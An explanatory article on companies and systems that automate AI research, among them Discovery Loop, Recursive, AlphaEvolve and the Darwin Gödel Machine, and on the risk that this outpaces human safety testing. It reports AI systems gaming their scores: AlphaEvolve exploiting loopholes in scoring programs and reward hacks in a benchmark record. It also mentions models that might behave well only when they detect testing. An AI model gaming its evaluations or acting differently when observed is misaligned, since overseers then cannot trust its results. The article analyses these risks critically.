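# Automating machine learning, science and engineering: the new AI research companies and the risk of accelerating progress

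## What it means to automate research, and why its speed is a safety question

Automated research is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to propose ideas, run experiments, analyse the results and use them to choose the next experiment. Scientists have long used computers for single parts of this work, such as calculation and statistics. Newer AI models called agents can take many steps towards a goal by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. An agent can do several parts of the research in a row, and in principle the whole repeated cycle, called the research loop.

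Since 2025, a group of new companies has set out to automate this loop. Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues founded one of them, Discovery Loop, in August 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, are trying to do the same in their own laboratories. Nearly all of these companies are starting with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

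### The steps of a research project

A small project from 2026 contains all the steps of automating research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, wanted to train a chatbot about as capable as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019 with 168 hours of training on 32 chips. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* recounts that he did it in three hours on a single computer with eight chips, then cut the time to just over two hours with some months of further work. In March he handed the job to an agent called Autoresearch. After two days the agent had cut the training time to one hour and 48 minutes, and five days later to one hour and 39 minutes, 18% better than Karpathy's best. Among other things, it had picked better starting values for the training run and widened the model's "attention" window. Karpathy had missed these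 changes, though he thought none of them particularly novel.

Such a project begins with a question, here whether a change to the training method gets a model to the same ability in less time. A person chose that question, and in late 2026 people still chose nearly all such questions. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output in August.

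The ideas also came mostly from people, though AI's part in them grew. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises a second OpenAI report, of 18 November, for which the company asked its staff about this. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers on pretraining (the first, general stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. All these accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to say afterwards who had an idea in a long conversation.

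The next step is to design the experiment, which means deciding what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to measure. Agents can do this well once the goal is settled. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 trial in which agents running on its model Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much of the gap they could close between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, the processing power that AI models and experiments run on. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly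 to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

AI has taken over coding more visibly than any other part of research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents finished only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for inference systems, the software that runs a trained model. These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted lines of all kinds of code, while OpenAI counted whole tasks, of one difficult kind, that an agent finished on its own. A model can write almost all the code in a project and still need an engineer's help to finish it.

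Then the experiment runs, which may take minutes for a toy model and far longer for a large one. Without help, agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one, according to the figures from Infobae. Agents also fix many of the failures. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team stopped. People still decide whether to repeat a promising experiment at full scale, which can tie up a lot of hardware.

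Reading a result involves plotting and tabulating it, which agents do, and deciding whether to believe it. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", low-quality work that somebody must check closely before anyone builds on it. Anthropic also says people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

The last step in the research loop is deciding what to try next, and Anthropic has tested its models on this directly. Its staff collected 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice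 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This comparison favoured the models, because the human had gone wrong in all of the chosen moments. On another 127 moments, where the human's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that a model could run the investigation.

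OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete longer sequences of these steps without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The company warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to give agents.

### Assisted research, autonomous research and recursive self-improvement

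People use "self-improving AI" for at least three different things. In assisted research, people choose the questions and judge the results while AI does part of the work. In autonomous research, AI carries a project from question to result without human decisions along the way. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. Technical papers use the term no more precisely than the press does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists under self-improvement work ranging from models revising their own answers to agents rewriting their own code to systems conducting AI research.

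*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the range from assisted to autonomous research into six levels. At level 0, AI is an ordinary computational tool. At level 1 it performs one bounded task, and at level 2 it joins several tasks while people intervene repeatedly. At level 3 it selects experiments, runs them and learns from the results, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. At level 4 it forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it finds important problems by itself. Autoresearch fits level 3 because it ran for a week without human intervention but was not free to choose another subject.

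Anthropic rates its research on a similar scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August 2026 Claude did 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found no area of this work at AL5.

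Recursion and autonomy can each occur without the other. Autoresearch worked almost alone, but the faster way it found to train Nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot, did not make Autoresearch better at research. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, is an instrument of assisted research, since people define its problems and decide how to score the answers. But it is also recursive to a small degree, because it uses language models to generate its proposals, and one of its discoveries sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

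Much public disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from different definitions of the term. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also counts weak, non-autonomous loops, which it describes as arguably already at work. Both claims can be true. The broader definition is more useful for understanding speed, because a laboratory's research can accelerate a great deal while people still take part in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly treats recursion as a property of the whole research and development system, of which the AI model is one part.

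The wider definition also makes it easy to claim too much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI reinforces this assistance, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Most of the figures above are evidence for the first claim, and the paper points out that such evidence does not establish the other two.

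### Why companies begin with machine learning

In January 2026 Richard Socher, who founded Recursive Superintelligence, one of the new companies, explained briefly why AI research can be automated: "AI is code, and AI can code" (quoted in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). A machine learning experiment consists of a program, some data and a computer to run them on, so an agent can write the program, run it and read the output without any physical lab work. It can also run many versions at once. Because a small training run may finish within hours, an agent can get through more rounds of experiments in a week than most laboratory sciences allow.

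Each run also produces a number, such as the time a model took to train or its error on data it has not seen. Having that number matters as much as the speed, because an agent that proposes a hundred changes is useful only if something can sort the good from the bad. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has illustrated this with AlphaZero, the company's 2017 game-playing system, which started with only the rules of chess and reached master level by midday and world-champion level by evening. It could improve that fast because every game ends in an undisputed result. Most of the real world offers no such check, but Hassabis said in remarks reported by Business Standard that mathematics and programming do, since a proof is either correct or not and software either runs or does not.

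Finally, the results of machine learning research can improve the agent that does the research. A better training method can yield a better model to run the agent on, whereas a better battery does not help an agent design the next one. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Discovery Loop means to use its research system on its own AI architectures first. That order makes sense for a company that hopes to move on to other sciences later.

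These advantages shrink as the experiments grow. A run that takes an hour on eight chips is cheap to repeat, but training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and what works on a small model may fail on a large one, as it partly did in Anthropic's trial. Compute is scarce even for rich companies, which have to divide it between paying customers, training new models and open-ended research. Some of the work is not digital. An agent may be able to tune a training run long before it can negotiate for a collection of unscanned scientific papers, and factories limit how quickly better chips can be made. A score is also a safe guide only as long as it measures what the researchers care about, and an agent can raise it without making the improvement they want, which researchers call reward hacking.

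### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to the new companies

The idea that machines might speed up their own development long predates any machine that could try it. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

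Good's argument does not establish how much better each new machine would be than the one that designed it, or how long the work would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may slow down even though every machine is cleverer than its maker. Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. The companies of 2026 start from agents that are very good at some steps of research and poor at others, so for them any explosion would have to begin while people still do part of the work.

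For decades the idea was only theoretical. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave it a mathematical form in his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical systems came with language models. The AI Scientist, from 2024, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers on the results, all within research environments that people had prepared. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025.

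After these demonstrations, investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into Socher's Recursive Superintelligence. The co-leads of a chip-design project at DeepMind founded Ricursive Intelligence to design chips for training better AI, and then Dean and his colleagues left Google for Discovery Loop. The established laboratories have set dates for automating research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

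### The safety concern

The risk is that AI capabilities may advance faster than people can test, understand or regulate them. Testing a model, finding out why it behaves as it does and passing a law all take time, and they do not speed up merely because research does. Anthropic already finds that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If laboratories let models do the checking too, they could end up with models whose safety only other models have verified, and a fault might pass unnoticed from one generation to the next. These problems could arise before AI automates all research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before then. Faster research could also help safety, since an agent that can do machine learning can also look for flaws in models, and OpenAI gives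 this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. Whether it helps depends on how much of the effort goes to safety. In one sample week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its compute for AI research and development to safety work, and OpenAI writes that it cannot assume progress in safety will keep pace.

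## Discovery Loop and the automated experiment

Discovery Loop intends to automate the whole research loop and run thousands of experiments at once. Its founders have published a plan, a fundraising announcement and a few figures about their progress, but they have not explained how their system works. The best guides are two earlier Google systems that ran much the same loop on narrower problems: neural architecture search, which co-founder Quoc Le helped invent, and AlphaEvolve.

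### The plan

Discovery Loop says on its home page, *Continuous Exploration*, that science is slow because people carry out each round of experiments by hand, one after another. The company plans to automate those rounds, starting with machine learning research and engineering. It then plans to be its "own first customer", using what it has automated to improve its own technology before moving to other fields, where it expects to handle "any learning loop with measurable outcomes".

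One practical reason Dean gave for this order is that a team that uses its own system quickly finds out what is wrong with it. He wrote this in his launch announcement, which the investor Radical Ventures reprinted in Jacobs and Dean's *Radical Reads Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*. In a conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li at Stanford in autumn 2026, reported in DeepTech深科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), he added that the first projects need no physical lab work, which is why the company is starting on hardware design as well. The order also matters for safety, because the work that could speed up AI itself comes before the benefits that the company describes to the public, such as better medicines and cheaper solar power.

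The founders and their backers describe the goal with different degrees of ambition. On its home page, the company says it hopes to take on the Grand Challenges of the US National Academy of Engineering, a list of fourteen problems that includes clean water and secure computer networks. In the launch announcement, Dean claimed only that the approach could help with "important subproblems" in nearly all of them. Radical Ventures, an investor, describes an autonomous system that does everything from hypothesis to analysis "without human intervention". According to a profile of Dean excerpted on the link blog skybrian-links, the founders seek AI that improves itself with "little or no help from humans". In a post of December 2026, Dean instead describes systems that help researchers and engineers solve harder problems, which would be assisted research. The company has not said whether it expects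 to reach assisted or autonomous research first.

### Launch, money and claims

Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Le and Oriol Vinyals announced the company on 5 August 2026. Dean and Ghemawat had built much of the software that lets Google run one job across thousands of machines, and Vinyals had co-led Gemini. Dean had been at Google for 27 years, but the idea for the company came together within a few weeks, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend*.

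Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that day that Google would be a founding investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud partner, and that the two companies would work together on a research framework for machine learning systems. His memo, in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, does not give the size of the stake. GeekWire reports that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year. Discovery Loop is therefore legally independent but relies on a frontier developer for the input that an automated laboratory needs most. Dean has argued that leaving a public company still gives the founders more freedom, telling the New York Times that they can now make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The law determines how far a public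 benefit corporation has to make such decisions.

In August Business Insider reported that Discovery Loop was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. In September Business Insider reported that the company was seeking more money at a valuation of $50 billion, though Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* notes that the terms could still change. On 2 December the company announced that it had closed a $1.2 billion seed round, normally a start-up's first and smallest. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, Alphabet (Google's parent company) took part, and more than 200 individuals invested, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The company did not disclose a valuation, so neither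 reported figure has been confirmed.

In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) also gave the first account of the work. The team had grown to 43 people, three of whom held the ACM Prize in Computing. Within days of the launch they had built their own version control, file storage, job scheduling and coding tools to control how agents change code and where experiments run. They had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on their models and infrastructure, and had begun to share early results with a few companies. Dean said they were "at least 10x as productive per person" as other organisations they had seen.

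These are the company's own claims, and the post does not include the data to check them. The number of loops is hard to interpret because Dean does not define a loop, which could be one experiment or a long series of them. At Stanford, about a month earlier, he had said that around 20 loops were running, presumably at one time, whereas the 5,000 is a total. That total averages about 294 loops a week over the 17 weeks since the launch. If each loop were a single experiment, that would be fewer than Google's neural architecture search ran ten years ago. If each contained hundreds of experiments, that would be a lot of work, but the number still would not show how many of them improved anything.

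The tenfold figure is weaker still. Dean mentions "various metrics" without naming them, and Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that it rests on the company's word alone. Even an accurate figure would not show how much of the gain came from automation, because a new company has no old code to maintain and few customers to support, and this one has hired unusually accomplished people. Measuring the system's contribution would require comparing similar people doing similar work with and without it, and counting results rather than code or experiments. Dean eventually wants to make experts in a field 20 to 50 times as productive, a target that DeepTech深科技 describes as still unproven.

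The home page and the December post contain neither a technical result that outsiders could reproduce nor a safety policy. The company is four months old and may not have written a paper yet. The omission of a safety policy is harder to excuse, because the company is already running agents that change its own models and infrastructure.

### Neural architecture search

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations. Its architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Researchers used to choose architectures by hand. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used a second network to choose the architecture. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs that a network must sort into ten classes, such as cats and ships.

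The second network, the controller, designs a network through a series of choices. For each layer, it chooses the height and width of the filters, the small windows through which the layer scans an image, from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels. It also chooses the number of filters, from 24, 36, 48 or 64, and which earlier layers to connect to it. A program then builds the network, trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 of the photographs and tests it on 5,000 others. The reward is the cube of the accuracy on those 5,000. Cubing widens the gap between good designs; for example, accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

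The search then uses this reward to adjust the controller. If a design earned the reward R, and recent designs earned b on average, the controller's parameters change in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(design)

Here P(design) is the probability the controller gave to that series of choices, and ∇ log P(design) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest. The update makes designs that beat the average more likely and those that fall below it less likely. The controller then proposes another batch, and the loop repeats.

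The search could not try every design. Each layer has 64 possible combinations of filter size and number, so a network of 15 layers has 64 to the power of 15, or about 10²⁷, before counting the connections. The search trained 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues later reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2018) that it took 28 days, or about 3,200 designs a week.

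The best of these designs got 5.5% of the test photographs wrong. Zoph and Le then changed the options available to the search and placed two layers that shrink the image, which reduced the error to 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand and reached 3.65%. The best human design of a similar kind had an error of 3.74%, and another, which used a technique they had left out of their search, had an error of 3.46%. A month of computation on 800 processors, with some manual changes by Zoph and Le, had produced a design roughly as accurate as those of human experts.

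Later work greatly reduced the computation the search needed, but also cast doubt on how much the search contributed. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), Pham, Guan, Zoph, Le and Dean let all the candidate networks share one set of trained weights instead of training each from scratch. Their search took less than a day on one processor, about a thousandth of the computation the original method used. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar picked designs at random, stopped training the poor ones early and did at least as well as the weight-sharing method. Much of the success had evidently come from the menu of design options, which people had written.

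At Stanford, Dean described a very similar procedure, a search for the best architecture for reading MRI scans. He gave it as an example of improvement that is not recursive, because the system running the search does not get better at research. He also said that ten years ago people had to write complicated code to define the range of a search, whereas now they can tell a language model in ordinary words what they want.

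### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a search that makes use of that change. A person now supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score each new version, instead of writing a menu of choices.

AlphaEvolve stores earlier programs with their scores in a database. In each round it puts some of them in a prompt, together with any instructions or background from the user. A language model then suggests an edit to the code. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. The scoring program runs the edited code, usually on easy tests first to reject bad ideas early, and promising versions go into the database for later rounds. The database also keeps programs that differ from the current best one,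 because a search that only edited its best program could get stuck on a decent idea and miss better ones.

The method resembles breeding, except that a language model makes the mutations, so most of them are at least sensible code and fewer attempts are needed. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions from its language model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands. With so few candidates, it is reasonable to spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one. On two of their problems, Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The results got worse without the evolutionary database, the background information in the prompt or the stronger language model, so the gains did not come from the number of guesses alone.

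AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that keeps an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres from sitting idle.

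AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini shows why a large improvement in one piece of code can be a small improvement overall. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which the chip has to cut into tiles small enough for its fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules, developing them on half of a collection of real matrix shapes and testing them on the other half. The new rules made the code 23% faster on average, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The system took days to do a job that would have taken DeepMind's engineers months.

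The two figures are consistent if this code accounted for about 5% of the training time. Code that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. If AlphaEvolve had made the same code infinitely fast, the run would still have taken about 95 days. Saving 1% is worthwhile when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a laboratory would need many such improvements in different parts of the process to train its models twice as fast.

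More efficient Gemini training also benefits AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, but Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said each feedback cycle took months.

### How many experiments fit in a week

At Stanford, Li told Dean that Silicon Valley uses "recursive self-improvement" too loosely, and asked whether the idea of endless acceleration was hype. Dean agreed that endless acceleration is unrealistic. He gave the example of an experiment that ends at 2 a.m. A researcher may not look at the result until 8, while an automated system can read it at once and start the next experiment, though the computer still needs time to run it. Such a system might also combine results from teams that would otherwise have to wait for one another.

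The effect of the missing six hours depends on how long a run lasts. Suppose each experiment depends on the result of the last. A researcher works from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, and takes an hour to read a result and start the next run. An agent works around the clock and takes six minutes. If a run lasts eight hours, the researcher can start one at 9 a.m., read the result at 5 p.m. and start another at 6 p.m., which ends at 2 a.m., as in Dean's example. The researcher completes ten runs a week. The agent needs 8.1 hours per round, so it completes about 21 in the week's 168 hours.

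| Length of a run | Runs per week, researcher | Runs per week, agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 | 153 | 6.1 times |
| 8 hours | 10 | 21 | 2.1 times |
| 7 days | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 times |

Automation therefore helps most with small, quick experiments and hardly at all with long ones. Dean told Li that teams such as Gemini's try ideas in many small experiments and then build the successful ones into the next large model. An agent could speed up the first stage but would still have to wait weeks for the second.

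The calculation also overstates the agent's advantage, because researchers rarely leave expensive chips idle overnight. If they have several independent ideas, they can queue the experiments before going home. A laboratory with 100 machines can fit at most 2,100 eight-hour runs into a week, whoever starts them. If its staff already keep the machines busy 90% of the time, an agent can add only 11% more runs. To speed up research further, it has to choose better experiments or make them shorter.

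Dean is right that a run takes time, but his argument leaves a gap because runs can be made shorter. Sharing weights reduced the compute needed for architecture search about a thousandfold, and an agent that found a similar trick would gain far more than it could by working nights. Dean's point rules out infinite speed, but it still allows for research several times faster than today's, which could already be too fast for the people who have to test the models.

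### What counts as a measurable outcome

Both Google systems depended on a program that could tell good results from bad ones without human help. Discovery Loop's promise to handle any loop with "measurable outcomes" therefore applies only to the parts of science that have trustworthy scores. Almost anything can be measured in some way, but an automated search will make thousands of attempts to raise a score, and some will score well through luck or reward hacking.

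The best scores directly measure what people want. A program can check a new matrix multiplication method against the correct answer, or time code on the chip that will run it. Much of AlphaEvolve's success came on problems like these. But when Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it sometimes exploited loopholes in their scoring programs instead of solving the problem, so they had to write stricter ones.

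Accuracy on photographs left out of training is a slightly weaker guide, since researchers reuse the same test photographs for years and may favour designs that happen to do well on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test photographs in the same way. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the networks that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones. This is mildly good news for automated research, because inflated scores can still guide a search if they rank the candidates correctly.

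Outside computing, a quick measurement often stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, and it can rank candidates in the wrong order. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their heartbeat is irregular, and in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that reliably made it more regular. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a trial that counted deaths instead. Of 755 patients on two of these drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. An automated laboratory told to improve heart rhythm would have ranked those drugs highly. Deaths could be measured, but that took about ten months and nearly 1,500 patients, and a scheduler cannot reduce either requirement.

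Discovery Loop's other Grand Challenges also have some parts that are easy to measure and others that are not. A machine can measure a solar cell's efficiency in minutes, but economical solar power also depends on manufacturing costs and on how the cell holds up over decades of weather. Nobody can count the security holes an agent has missed, although it is easy to count those it has found. Dean's more modest phrase, "important subproblems", suits these fields better than the promise on the home page, because many subproblems have a good measure of success even where the whole problem has none.

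Li said at Stanford that a system built around experiments might be poor at theory, because Newton and Einstein changed physics largely by reasoning. Dean replied that such a system could also propose theories from existing data and keep looking for simpler ones that explain more. The system could score how well a theory fits the data, but whether one theory explains more than another is partly a matter of judgement, and physicists have sometimes taken decades to settle it. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof completely, mathematicians value more than correctness. When they look for a proof, they often invent methods that later solve other problems. Dean acknowledged that AI may produce proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that are hundreds of pages long and from which people learn little. He still saw a use for them, because knowing that a statement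 is true can encourage people to look for a better argument.

Discovery Loop's first field has the same unevenness. Training time, memory use and error on held-back data are easy to score. It is much harder to score whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, or whether it behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers can turn some safety problems into numbers, as Anthropic did in its trial of weaker models supervising stronger ones. But unless a company puts effort into building better safety tests, an automated research loop will tend to make AI faster and more capable sooner than it makes AI safer, because speed and capability are easier to measure.

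## Recursive Superintelligence and programs that rewrite themselves

Discovery Loop plans to improve its own tools as a step toward work in other fields, while Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, makes self-improvement its main aim. On its home page, Recursive calls recursively self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. The best public example of a program that rewrites itself is the Darwin Gödel Machine, described in a 2025 paper that co-founder Jeff Clune wrote with several people who now work at the company.

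### The company and its first results

Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, leads Recursive with Tim Rocktäschel, who ran the teams on open-endedness and self-improvement at Google DeepMind. The company emerged from secrecy in May 2026, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. GV, Alphabet's venture capital firm, led the round with Greycroft, so Alphabet has money in both Recursive and Discovery Loop. The Next Web reported that Recursive had fewer than 30 employees and no product, and planned to launch a "Level 1" autonomous training system by mid-year.

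Like Discovery Loop, Recursive is starting with AI research and intends to move on to other sciences. In a talk on 1 July, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that the later stage would need existing knowledge, measurements of the world, simulations of what cannot be measured directly, and finally physical laboratories.

Three weeks earlier, the company had published its first results in a post, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The post reports that Recursive's system ran the whole research loop on three machine learning problems and beat the best known result on each. The first problem was to train the best possible version of Nanochat, the small chatbot that Autoresearch had worked on, in five minutes on one chip. Models were scored in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Dozens of people and hundreds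 of their agents had brought the score down to 0.9372, and Recursive's system reached 0.9109. The system also cut the time needed to train another small model to a set standard from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. For the third problem, it wrote faster versions of 235 kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. This raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

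Recursive chose these problems partly because they have clear scores and allow quick experiments, and because it could protect the scoring against reward hacking. It also removed minor reward hacks from the previous Nanochat record before measuring its own system against it. The training-speed result is less certain, since the gain is under 3% and, according to the write-up of Socher's talk, the official timing was still pending. It is also unclear how much the system invented. On Nanochat, it added a lookup table for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes little compute and builds on known techniques.

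In July Recursive agreed to buy $410 million of cloud computing from Amazon over several years, nearly two-thirds of the amount of its May funding round. In the joint announcement (Amazon, 2026), Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". Its final training time did beat a record that people had spent two years improving, but the 3% gain is not equivalent to two years of progress.

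Socher does not call these results recursive self-improvement. He reserves the term for a system that can find its own shortcomings and change all of its parts, including the way it was trained. When AI improves something else, "That's just improvement," he told TechCrunch in the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*.

### Open-ended search

The company plans to get from one to the other through "open-ended" search. Like AlphaEvolve's database, an open-ended search keeps an archive of varied solutions. It builds on unpromising ones as well as the best, because a worse solution may lead to a much better one. Biological evolution often works this way. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm long before any flew with them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the idea came from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution's constant novelty in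 software.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the programs in the archive are the agents that do the programming, whereas AlphaEvolve's search does not change AlphaEvolve itself.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that contained the model's instructions and tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite all of it. The language model stayed fixed, and only the code around it could change. Changing that code is a programming job, so the agent could do it.

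In each round, the search picks a parent from the archive. The choice depends on the share of test problems the agent has solved, α, and on how many working children it already has, n:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first part favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive.

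Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of the problems and has nine children, the second solves 40% and has none, and the third solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.050, 0.269 and 0.047, so the search picks the first agent 14% of the time, the second 73% and the third 13%. The search has already built on the best agent many times, so it now tries a weak but unexplored one almost as often.

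Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem the parent failed to solve. It then describes one general improvement, such as a better tool. The parent receives this description as an ordinary programming task and edits its own code to make the change, which produces the child.

The child then attempts 10 programming problems, mainly to test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solved over 40% of these 60 problems and ranked among the two best agents so far attempted another 140 for a more accurate score. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children in the main experiment qualified.

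Keeping children that scored worse than their parents turned out to be useful. Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, were such children, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

### The results and the comparison runs

The main run lasted 80 rounds, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and repeated it on Polyglot, a set of shorter problems in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

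| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, each agent had to build on the last one, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

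The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the best test of recursion, because its agents get better at solving problems but the agent that modifies them does not. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so ordinary search could account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement and self-modification for the rest. Some direct evidence also suggests that the agents got better at modifying themselves. In the full system, 51% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

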